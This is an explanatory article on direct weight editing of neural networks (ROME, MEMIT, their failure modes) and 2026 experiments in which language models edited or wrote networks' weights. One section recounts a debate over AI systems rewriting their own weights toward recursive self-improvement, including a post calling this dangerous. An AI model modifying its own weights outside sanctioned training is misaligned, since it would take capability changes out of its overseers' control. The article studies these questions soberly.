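# Editing a neural network's weights directly, and whether networks could rewrite themselves

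## What it would mean for a network to rewrite itself

Model editing changes what a trained neural network does by altering some of its weights, the stored numbers that determine what the network computes, without training the whole network again. Researchers developed it largely to correct facts in language models, with methods such as ROME. In November 2026 several groups reported that language models could design such edits to other networks and to their own weights. These experiments bear on the old question of whether an AI system could improve itself by changing its own workings directly, or whether new abilities will keep coming from training.

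### Weights, layers and training

A language model chains together many simple arithmetic operations on strings of numbers that stand for words. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the model's weights determine whether it produces gibberish or fluent text, and a large model can have billions or even trillions of weights.

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every token's current vector, called its hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's hidden state separately. Both parts end in a matrix, a rectangular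 table of weights, whose output the model adds to the hidden state.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) gives the sizes for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Its hidden state has 1,024 numbers, and the last matrix of each MLP layer takes in 3,584. For every token, the matrix multiplies each of its 3,584 columns by one of the incoming numbers and adds up the results. The layer can therefore add only combinations of these columns to the hidden state, and the incoming numbers set how much of each column it adds for a given token. Changing a column changes what the model adds whenever that column is used.

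Running a network from input to output in this way is called a forward pass, and it does not change the weights. Training does. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, changes the weights in many small steps, each calculated to reduce the error on examples. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs 2 × w, but the correct output is 6. When w is 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error at that point as −16, so raising w slightly reduces the error. A step of one twentieth of the slope's size raises w to 1.8, and the squared error falls to 5.76. A training run repeats this process many times, adjusting all the weights at each step.

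Trained weights are hard to read partly because no one decides during training what each weight should stand for. A single concept also usually involves many weights, and each weight takes part in many concepts. The layout is arbitrary too. If a programmer shuffles the 3,584 inner units of an MLP layer and moves their weights with them, the table looks different but the network computes exactly the same thing. *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces the complaint that weights are meaningless numbers from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who made a version of it in 1988, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If people can't interpret the weights, training looks like the only possible way to program the network.

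Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of networks, have helped to explain how language models represent concepts and carry out certain simple tasks. Editing relies on this kind of partial knowledge. An editor only needs to understand enough of the model to pick a matrix and a direction.

### Two edits worked by hand

The simplest targeted change is a rank-one edit, which adds to a matrix the product of one column vector and one row vector. Call the vector that enters a matrix a key. Let the matrix W be the 2×2 identity, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose an editor wants the key (1, 0) to produce (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The output must change by (−1, 1). The editor multiplies that change, written as a column, by the key, written as a row:

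ΔW = (−1, 1)ᵀ (1, 0)

(If the key's length is not 1, the editor also divides by its length squared.) The result has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which maps the key (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended.

The edit also unintentionally changes the outputs for other keys. Each output shifts by (−1, 1) times the dot product of its key with the edited key, (1, 0) (the sum of the products of their matching entries). For the key (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6, so its output goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If (1, 0) stood for one city and (0.6, 0.8) for a similar city, correcting a fact about one would have garbled the output for the other. Only keys at right angles to the edited key, such as (0, 1), keep their original outputs.

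An editor who knows the key (0.6, 0.8) in advance can protect it by choosing a different row vector. The row (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8), so the edit makes the intended change and leaves the output for the similar key unchanged. However, it also changes the output for (0, 1), which the plain edit had left alone.

| Key | Output before | After the plain edit | After the protected edit |
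|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

Real matrices have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep keys separate, but ordinary text produces far more keys than dimensions. Some overlap is therefore unavoidable, and the editor can only choose where the damage is likely to matter least.

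Direction removal starts from the output side. It weakens what a matrix writes along one direction u of the hidden state, where u is a vector of length 1:

W ← W − α u uᵀ W

The product uᵀW gives the component of each column of W along u, and the formula subtracts α times that component from the column. Take the identity matrix again, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1. The new matrix has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). The key (1, 0) used to produce (1, 0), which has a component of 0.6 along u. It now produces (0.64, −0.48), whose component along u is zero. With α = 0.5, half the component would remain. Values above 1 reverse it. As Barry points out, α = 6 turns a column's component of +a along u into −5a.

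Removing a direction is also a rank-one edit, with −αu as the column and uᵀW as the row. A fact edit targets one key, whereas direction removal affects everything the matrix writes along u, whichever key triggered it. It therefore suits general faults, such as a network's tendency to repeat itself.

An editor still has to find u. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a typical method, which takes the difference between a layer's average output on a model's wrong answers and its average output on the right ones, then scales that difference to length 1. This requires only forward passes, but it is imprecise because u reflects anything that separates the two groups. Wrong answers come disproportionately from hard problems, for instance, so part of u may reflect difficulty rather than error.

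### Four things an edit might do

Both formulas describe how the numbers change. What the change achieves depends on what the network had already learned.

The most modest use is to change a stored fact, so that a model names a country's new prime minister instead of the old one. The edit supplies one association, which the model uses with abilities it learned in training, such as understanding the question and forming a sentence.

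An edit can also repair damage. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise and tested whether a model could repair a copy of itself. The undamaged network's performance is a natural ceiling for the repair.

A third possibility is to unblock an ability that a model has learned but fails to show because of a fault. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of space. Barry reports that 93% of its answers to a standard set of mathematics problems ended this way, so its score was a poor measure of how much mathematics it knew.

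Finally, an edit might add an ability the model never learned. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent attempt this with skills such as multiplying 20-digit numbers.

A test score doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or has it but is blocked from using it, since the model fails either way. Before each editing session, Fan and colleagues therefore record how many answers run out of space or end in repetition, and how often the finished answers are right. If most finished answers are right, the ability is probably there but blocked, although the model may have finished only the easier problems. Another check is to put help in the prompt. A model that succeeds with instructions already has most of what it needs. Rivadeneira Quintero treats an ability as absent when the model fails even with help; one of the small models in those experiments could not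 keep track of shuffled objects even when the prompt spelled out the algorithm.

The distinction matters because only adding missing abilities could replace training as a source of new ones. The other three kinds of edit rely on what training has already put in the network. Repair can restore what the network used to do. Unblocking can raise performance a great deal, but only up to what the model learned, and an AI that kept removing its own faults would eventually run short of faults worth removing. Headline results don't show which kind of edit produced them. Fan and colleagues formally define the goal of self-rewriting, in which a model edits its own weights by reasoning and code, as higher accuracy on held-out problems, which played no part in finding or choosing the edit. This is a sensible guard against edits that only fit the practice problems, but unblocking an ability can meet the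 goal just as well as adding a missing one.

To add an ability by hand, the editor also has to know how the task is done, which gradient descent doesn't require. Multiplication has a known procedure that an agent can translate into weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that language models, given the mechanics of an unpublished game, wrote networks that played it well, and describes these networks as programs in network form. It proposes that the writer first works out a symbolic solution and then expresses it in weights. If so, writing weights by hand can add abilities that a person or an AI can spell out as a program. It would be much less useful for judging whether an essay is persuasive, because nobody has a program for that, while training only needs examples.

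### The dispute over self-modification

The most ambitious case for direct self-modification, a 2023 forum post titled *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, predates these experiments. It imagines an artificial general intelligence good enough at interpretability to write down the algorithms its own network runs. The post argues that such a system could then replace parts of the network with ordinary code and improve that code by reasoning, without expensive training runs. It would need only its weights, pen and paper. The author considers this dangerous and wants laboratories to forbid it.

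The author says the argument assumes that networks can be turned into algorithms, that algorithms are easier to reason about than weights, and that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware, and calls the last assumption the "shakiest". The evidence is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers found that it used a roundabout method for a job a programmer could do in a few lines of code.

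In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that arithmetic is a special case. The commenter argued that planning may contain a search procedure that could be written as code, but that the search works only because large networks produce good guesses about which options are worth pursuing, and those guesses can't be compressed into anything simpler. Turning a network into fixed code would also prevent it from learning further. For most of what language models do, the commenter's argument seems to me stronger than the post's, because the post's only worked example is a task for which a short program was already known to exist.

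Another commenter doubted that a network could understand itself. Large networks seem to represent more features than they have units, so fully understanding one might take a larger network, which would itself take a still larger one to understand. The author replied that networks have some modular structure and that an AI could study itself piece by piece. This reply works for small repairs, since removing a direction requires knowledge of only one direction in a few matrices. Redesigning how a model reasons would require far more knowledge, and the reply doesn't resolve the doubt about whether a network could acquire it.

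Experiments in November 2026 gave the optimists more concrete support. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "weight-space programming" for reading and writing weights by reasoning. They predict that language models will soon optimise networks' weights natively, replacing today's simple training algorithms. Fan and colleagues go further and call self-rewriting a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successor and the improved system then repeats the process.

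Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, takes the opposite view. He compares editing weights to editing a compiled program, the machine-readable file that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can edit that file directly, but the best way to change a program is to rewrite the source code and compile it again. He argues that the best way to update a model's weights is similarly to train it, and that AI will speed up AI research by improving training.

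*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a similar route. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". The essay's evidence concerns ordinary research and engineering. As of May 2026, Claude, the company's AI, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. An AI could build a successor this way without being able to read its own weights or the successor's, because gradient descent would still calculate them. If Anthropic is right about the route, recursive self-improvement does not require a network to rewrite itself. The main gap that the essay identifies is judgement in choosing goals, and hand-editing weights would not obviously close it.

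## ROME and MEMIT: editing facts, and how the edits go wrong

Facts are a convenient test of direct editing because each one has a definite right answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. They split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is located in" and Seattle. An edit replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris, and should leave the model's other knowledge unchanged.

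### Finding where the model recalls a fact

The researchers first used a method they call causal tracing to look for where the model recalls a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers record every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they add the same noise but restore one hidden state from the first run, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information the model needed.

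They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a subject's name and output the subject's properties, which attention later carries to the end of the sentence.

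### Writing the new fact

ROME treats the last matrix of an MLP layer as a key-value store. The matrix's input is the key, which represents the subject of a fact, and its output is the value, which encodes the subject's properties. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18.

To get the key, ROME runs the model on several short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening. It averages the vectors that enter the matrix at the last token of the name, so that the key works in varied contexts.

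ROME has no formula for the value, so it finds one by gradient descent. It substitutes a trial vector for the MLP layer's output at that token and adjusts the vector for at most 20 steps, until the model predicts "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. This search is a small optimisation of the same type as training, but it adjusts one vector and leaves the weights fixed.

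An edit that only has to suppress something can skip ROME's search for a vector. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient-free formula to stop models from reproducing memorised text. Its main method lowers the probability of words the model already produces. ROME's task is harder because its vector has to lead all the later layers to a new answer.

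With the key k\* and the value v\* in hand, ROME calculates the change to the matrix W in one step:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This is the plain rank-one edit, except that it includes C, a covariance matrix that measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction among the keys. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the row along heavily used directions, where an edit would disturb the most text.

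For example, suppose ordinary keys have an average squared size of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, and the edited key is (1, 1). A plain rank-one edit uses the row (0.5, 0.5), so an ordinary key (1, 0) receives half of the change. ROME uses the row (0.1, 0.9), which still gives the edited key the full change but gives (1, 0) only a tenth of it. The key (0, 1) receives nine tenths, which matters less because ordinary keys tend to be smaller along the second axis.

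The main test used 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset built for the purpose. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. ROME succeeded on 100% of the facts as worded in the edit and on 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the true answer had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, also reached 100% on the edited wording, but its score on similar subjects was only 40.4%. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy both before and after the edit. These results were strong for 2022, though GPT-2 XL is very small by current standards.

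### Thousands of facts at once

ROME performs poorly when it has to make many corrections. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which is designed to write many facts in a single batch. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, which keeps the change to any one matrix small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8.

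For each fact, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find the hidden state that layer 8 should produce. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the keys after each layer, because an edit to one layer alters what enters the next. Within a layer, the update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the changes still needed in their outputs. C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly the layer preserves old associations. ROME makes its one key produce exactly the chosen value, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between all the new facts and what the layer already stores.

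Meng and colleagues compared the methods after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J:

| Method | New fact preferred | New fact preferred when rephrased | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |

ROME scored at chance, and its performance began to decline at around 32 edits. Fine-tuning scored well on the new facts but made the model's writing highly repetitive. MEMIT kept the text fluent, but its score on similar subjects fell by about ten points.

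### What an edited model actually writes

All these scores compare the probabilities a model gives to two answers, and ranking the right answer higher is easier than producing it. Many other tests use teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer so far and checks only whether the model predicts the next token. A model that would have gone wrong at the first word can still score well on the rest. Hakimi and colleagues found this problem with memorised text. Using teacher forcing, they identified 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B might reproduce, but only 634 passed a somewhat stricter similarity test when the model had to generate the text unaided.

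*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports a similar drop for facts. On its QAEdit questions, ROME's success rate on a 7-billion-parameter chat model fell from 95.5% under the usual test to 58.5% under realistic conditions, and MEMIT's fell from 92.9% to 55.2%. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so damage from earlier edits cannot explain the drop.

Even a successful edit often fails to carry over to closely related questions. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. This is because ROME computes the key from the subject's name, and a prompt that names the city instead produces a different key.

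Editing can also harm a model's ability to infer inverse relations in general. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on an artificial world in which many relations had an inverse, much as "adviser of" has "advisee of". Before editing, the model correctly answered 94% to 99% of questions about inverse relations that its training data had never stated directly. After ROME edits meant to correct the model's mistakes, its accuracy on these questions fell by about 22 percentage points on average.

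Editing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. If a model is edited to give a country a new president, its answer about the president's birthplace should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark for them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results.

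*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia. The edited model should then answer "cheesesteaks" when asked which food is associated with the city he comes from. On questions of this type, the model ranked the edited object (here, "Philadelphia") above the right answer 43% of the time after MEMIT edits and 33% after ROME edits. On questions about a different property of the same subject, such as Hughes's profession, the rates were 73% for MEMIT and 57% for ROME. After MEMIT edits, the model had often learned to produce the new object whenever the subject came up.

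Ye and colleagues trace part of this problem to the gradient-descent search. ROME and MEMIT take very large steps, which produce vectors far longer than any the model normally uses. With more, smaller steps, MEMIT overfitted less than a version that other researchers had designed to prevent overfitting. So the way these methods run the search affects how well an edit generalises, even though the edit succeeds on its target either way.

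### Editing without finding the fact

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts, since edits generalised best in the middle layers that tracing had picked out on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 individual facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layers that tracing picks out for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

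ROME and MEMIT successfully edited many facts that appeared to be stored well outside the layers they change. A likely explanation is that an edit overrides the old fact but leaves it in the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They split an edited matrix into rank-one pieces and deleted the largest few, without knowing what the edit had been. In GPT-2 XL, deleting eleven pieces restored the original answer for 94.5% of ROME edits. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the best results were 80% and 63%.

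An editor can change a model's answer without knowing where the model stores it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to edit a network they only partly understand, but less so for precise editing. Hase and colleagues conclude that a better understanding of how a model works may not always show how best to change it.

### How damage builds up

The harm from a single edit is often too small to notice, but it accumulates. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J up to 1,000 times in a row with ROME. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit made the model forget almost all the earlier ones and lose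 the ability to do the ordinary tasks. After that, new edits stopped working.

Some of these breaking edits ruined the model even when they were the first edit made to it. On average they moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. Gupta and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of ROME. It may apply only to the original version, since later work, including that of Youssef and colleagues, also uses an improved one called r-ROME. MEMIT had no single edits of this kind, but it too collapsed after about 1,400 edits made one at a time. Its success with 10,000 facts came from a single batch, where it could account for all the new facts together. A model that needs corrections every week would not get that advantage.

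Experiments by Nishi and colleagues suggest why an edit to one fact harms others. Their artificial world has 2,048 entities arranged in three separate rings, and the facts state which entity lies one to four steps from another in either direction. As the transformer learned these facts, its hidden states also formed a ring. A false edit that moved an entity's neighbour by one step lowered accuracy by about 2 points on facts in a ring the edit was not meant to change. Moving it two steps lowered accuracy by 67 points, and three steps by about 75. The researchers also measured how much each edit distorted the distances between all the entities' hidden states, an effect they call representation shattering. The distortion grew with the size of the move, and across their corrective edits it correlated closely with the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905).

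On this account, an edit does widespread damage because related entities share one structure, and forcing one of them into a distant position distorts the whole structure. The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 3, whose hidden states for the months form a circle. They used MEMIT to insert false statements about which month follows which. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the circle distorted and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. They acknowledge that this isn't proof, and the clearest figures come from a two-layer network. Still, the account fits the other failures well. If it is right, an edit does more damage when the new fact contradicts a lot of what the model knows than when it fits the existing structure.

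One response is to protect existing knowledge more strictly. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, restricts each update to the null space of the keys being preserved, the directions at right angles to them. The protected edit in the two-key example did this on a small scale. A real model has far more keys than dimensions, so the protection can only be approximate. It also applies to the keys of one layer, whereas shattering concerns how entities relate to each other in the hidden states. Nishi and colleagues included AlphaEdit in their study and report that larger moves caused more distortion with the other methods as well as with ROME.

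### Better results on recent chat models

By 2026 most researchers believed that edited models could not reason properly with their new facts. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues showed that this apparent failure was partly a result of how the models had been tested. In the usual tests, a model completes a sentence fragment, without a chance to reason first. Ye and colleagues instead asked edited models two-step questions as an ordinary user would, in the chat format and with no extra instructions. Another language model scored how well each answer used the new fact, and its scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 100.

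On a scale from 0 to 100, ROME scored 55 with Llama-3.1-8B and 66 with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 3 and 6 for the unedited models. In one case, the researchers edited the model to place a German railway station in Switzerland, then asked for the official languages of the station's country. Qwen3.5-9B placed the station in Switzerland and listed German, French, Italian and Romansh. In about 81% of its correct answers, the ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B worked through the steps in order, much as the unedited model does.

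Ye and colleagues argue that the editor only has to install the first fact, because recent models have learned to combine facts on their own. The distribution of scores supports this. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 57% of answers got full marks and 24% got zero, as one would expect if the edit either gives the model a fact it can reason from correctly or has no effect. Stronger models also scored higher, but the range was modest, and even Qwen1.5-0.5B, a much smaller and older model, scored 50 with ROME.

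The finding is real but narrow. Each test made one edit to a fresh model, so the tests didn't measure the collapse that follows hundreds of edits. The questions needed only two steps, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. The size of the improvement is also unclear, because the chat scores and the older completion scores measure different things. The older problem remained as well. When the same Qwen3.5-9B completed sentences about other properties of an edited subject, it still preferred the edited object 67% of the time after ROME and 75% after MEMIT. The result fits reasonably well with *The Mirage of Model Editing*, where ROME succeeded on 58.5% of direct questions. In ordinary use, a classic edit seems to work a little more than half the time, and when it does, a good model can reason with it.

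In all these experiments, people chose the subject, the relation and the new object, and the method calculated how to write that association into the weights. Neither ROME nor MEMIT can detect that a fact is out of date or choose a better replacement. They are also of little use for editing skills. Meng and colleagues say that MEMIT's approach does not cover mathematical or procedural knowledge, or reasoning about space and time.

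## GPT-6 Astra edits and writes other networks

On November 2, 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT published experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to work out for itself what to change in a network, a decision that ROME and MEMIT leave to a person. Its tasks included naming the game a network plays, repairing a faulty language model and writing a network from scratch, without being allowed to use gradient descent.

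They present all this as one skill, "natively" reading and writing weights, but Astra's access to the networks varied widely. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, goes through the experiments one by one. Astra read raw weights without tools in only three of them, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Whenever the network was a language model, Astra wrote Python programs to analyse it, and in the best-known experiment it also ran the model repeatedly. Honnibal argues that these successes would imply a deep capability if one technique had produced them all, but Astra used different techniques. The criticism is fair, so each result has to be assessed separately.

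### Stopping Qwen's loops

In the best-known experiment, Astra's task was to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra had the model's weights in a Python session, a set of practice problems and a limit of 50 forward passes, each of which could cover hundreds of problems. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt also mentioned looping as a possible problem, though it did not suggest a fix.

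After confirming that Qwen got stuck in loops, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of useful reasoning and a version of it that kept repeating itself. Astra ran the texts through Qwen, recorded the hidden states at one layer and took the difference between the two groups' averages as the loop direction.

Astra then applied direction removal to the last matrix of the MLP in layers 15 and 19. Barry took these results on practice problems from the logs that the MIT researchers released:

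| Columns edited in each layer | Strength (α) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 selected | 6 | 55% |

As a control, Astra tried a random direction, which raised accuracy only to 12.5%, so the gain did not come from just disturbing the two layers. For the final edit, Astra picked the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most strongly along the loop direction when Qwen was looping. At α = 6, these columns push the model away from looping. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

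Astra found the direction in 15 minutes but took about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the whole session involved 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage. Barry realised that most of the search amounted to solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, by trial and error. Given Astra's direction, a solver matched the edit's results while changing an eighth as many weights, and each run took about a minute.

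The MIT team then tested the edited model on standard benchmarks:

| Measure | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

This is a clear case of a blocked ability. The edited model finished about two thirds of its MATH-500 answers, and roughly seven in ten of those were right. The edit could not have supplied the mathematics, because it only adds a varying amount of one fixed vector to the hidden state at each token. Instruction following also improved threefold, although Astra had worked only on mathematics problems. One would expect this if looping had been holding back both abilities.

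The researchers ran the same experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. They concluded that Astra's edits could remove an obstacle but could not add an ability the model lacked. Other edits might still have worked on Gemma, but the result fits the explanation that Qwen improved because it stopped looping.

It is less clear how reliably Astra finds such an edit. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that a larger budget of forward passes did not always help. With 10 passes, Astra raised the IFEval score to 49.0%. With 25, IFEval reached only 39.9% and MATH-500 only 14.1%, far below the result with 50. Since Astra had one attempt at each budget, luck may explain much of the difference. Maier also points out that the MIT team did not compare the edit with easier ways of stopping loops, such as changing how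 the model samples its next token. This matters because the gain depends on the sampling settings. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which the gain shrinks sharply under other settings.

The method was not new. Wang and colleagues show that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique that shifts a model's hidden states in a chosen direction while it runs. Goedecke writes that he would have tried the same steps: write looping and normal texts, compare the hidden states, and trim the weights most responsible for the difference. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, describes Astra as "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". That description fits the logs better than "native" editing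 does, because Astra formed a hypothesis, tested it against a control and adjusted the edit until it worked.

Wang and colleagues credit Astra with one good choice because they found that its short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own output. The advantage was smaller in Barry's comparison, where his edits scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with one from Qwen's output.

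### Writing networks from nothing

Astra also repaired a network that controlled a car in a physics game. The car had to reverse before jumping a ramp, and the network failed all 256 attempts. Astra saw a recording of one failure and the network's weights as text. In a single reply, without tools, it changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. The success rates don't establish whether the original network had never learned the manoeuvre or had learned it but was prevented from starting it. Maier also notes that this was one edit on one task.

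Takehi and colleagues tested whether Astra could write a network starting with every weight at zero, where there is no hidden ability to unblock. They gave Astra the rules and source code of three games from MinAtar, a miniature version of the Atari games that researchers use as a benchmark. For each game, Astra had to write all 20,486 weights of a network in one reply, without using tools or testing the network. Its Breakout network scored 517 points, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Astra's network scored slightly lower than the trained one in Asterix (53 against 55) and much lower in Seaquest (53 against 89).

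The Breakout comparison favors Astra because the trained network was probably poor. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute note that other researchers' tuned version of PPO scored 679, though perhaps under different scoring. The writing result still held up when they repeated the experiment three times, with Astra's networks scoring 514, 550 and 307. They also asked for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, which exist nowhere else. These averaged 515 on both games, while a network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either. Astra was therefore not copying a network it had seen in training.

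Astra's standard Breakout network is a short program written as weights. It ignores the bricks, has only 815 non-zero weights, and uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle there, using weights so large that its units act as on/off switches.

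To check this, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

The researchers also asked several models to write their strategies directly as Python, a baseline that the MIT work lacked, as Maier had pointed out. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 but a network that scored only 31. Astra, released in September, scored 696 with a program and 457 on average with its networks. So models could devise a good strategy before they could express it in weights, and ordinary code still works better than the networks they write.

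Go needed a larger network and more feedback. Astra used Python to write a network with 1.5 million weights for a 9×9 board, and built in rules about features such as liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. Against a network of the same size that had trained on 20.5 million games, it won 26% to 43% of games when Astra could not run it during design. When Astra could use 50 forward passes to test and revise it, it won 70% to 79%, so much of its strength came from testing.

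People can recognise a handwritten 4 but can't easily write down rules that cover every way of drawing one. So Goworek and colleagues used handwritten digit recognition to test Astra without a program to compile. Astra again had one reply, no tools and no images to learn from. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, then compared their outputs with several imagined versions of each digit.

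| Method | Test images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra (average of three networks) | 50% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82% |
| Training a network of the same design | 97% |

Guessing would score about 10%, so Astra turned a rough idea of what digits look like into working weights. Its networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of 9s. The comparison is uneven because the other two methods used the training images, but learning from examples is the advantage of training. The result supports the view that writing weights by hand works best when the writer can state the solution as rules.

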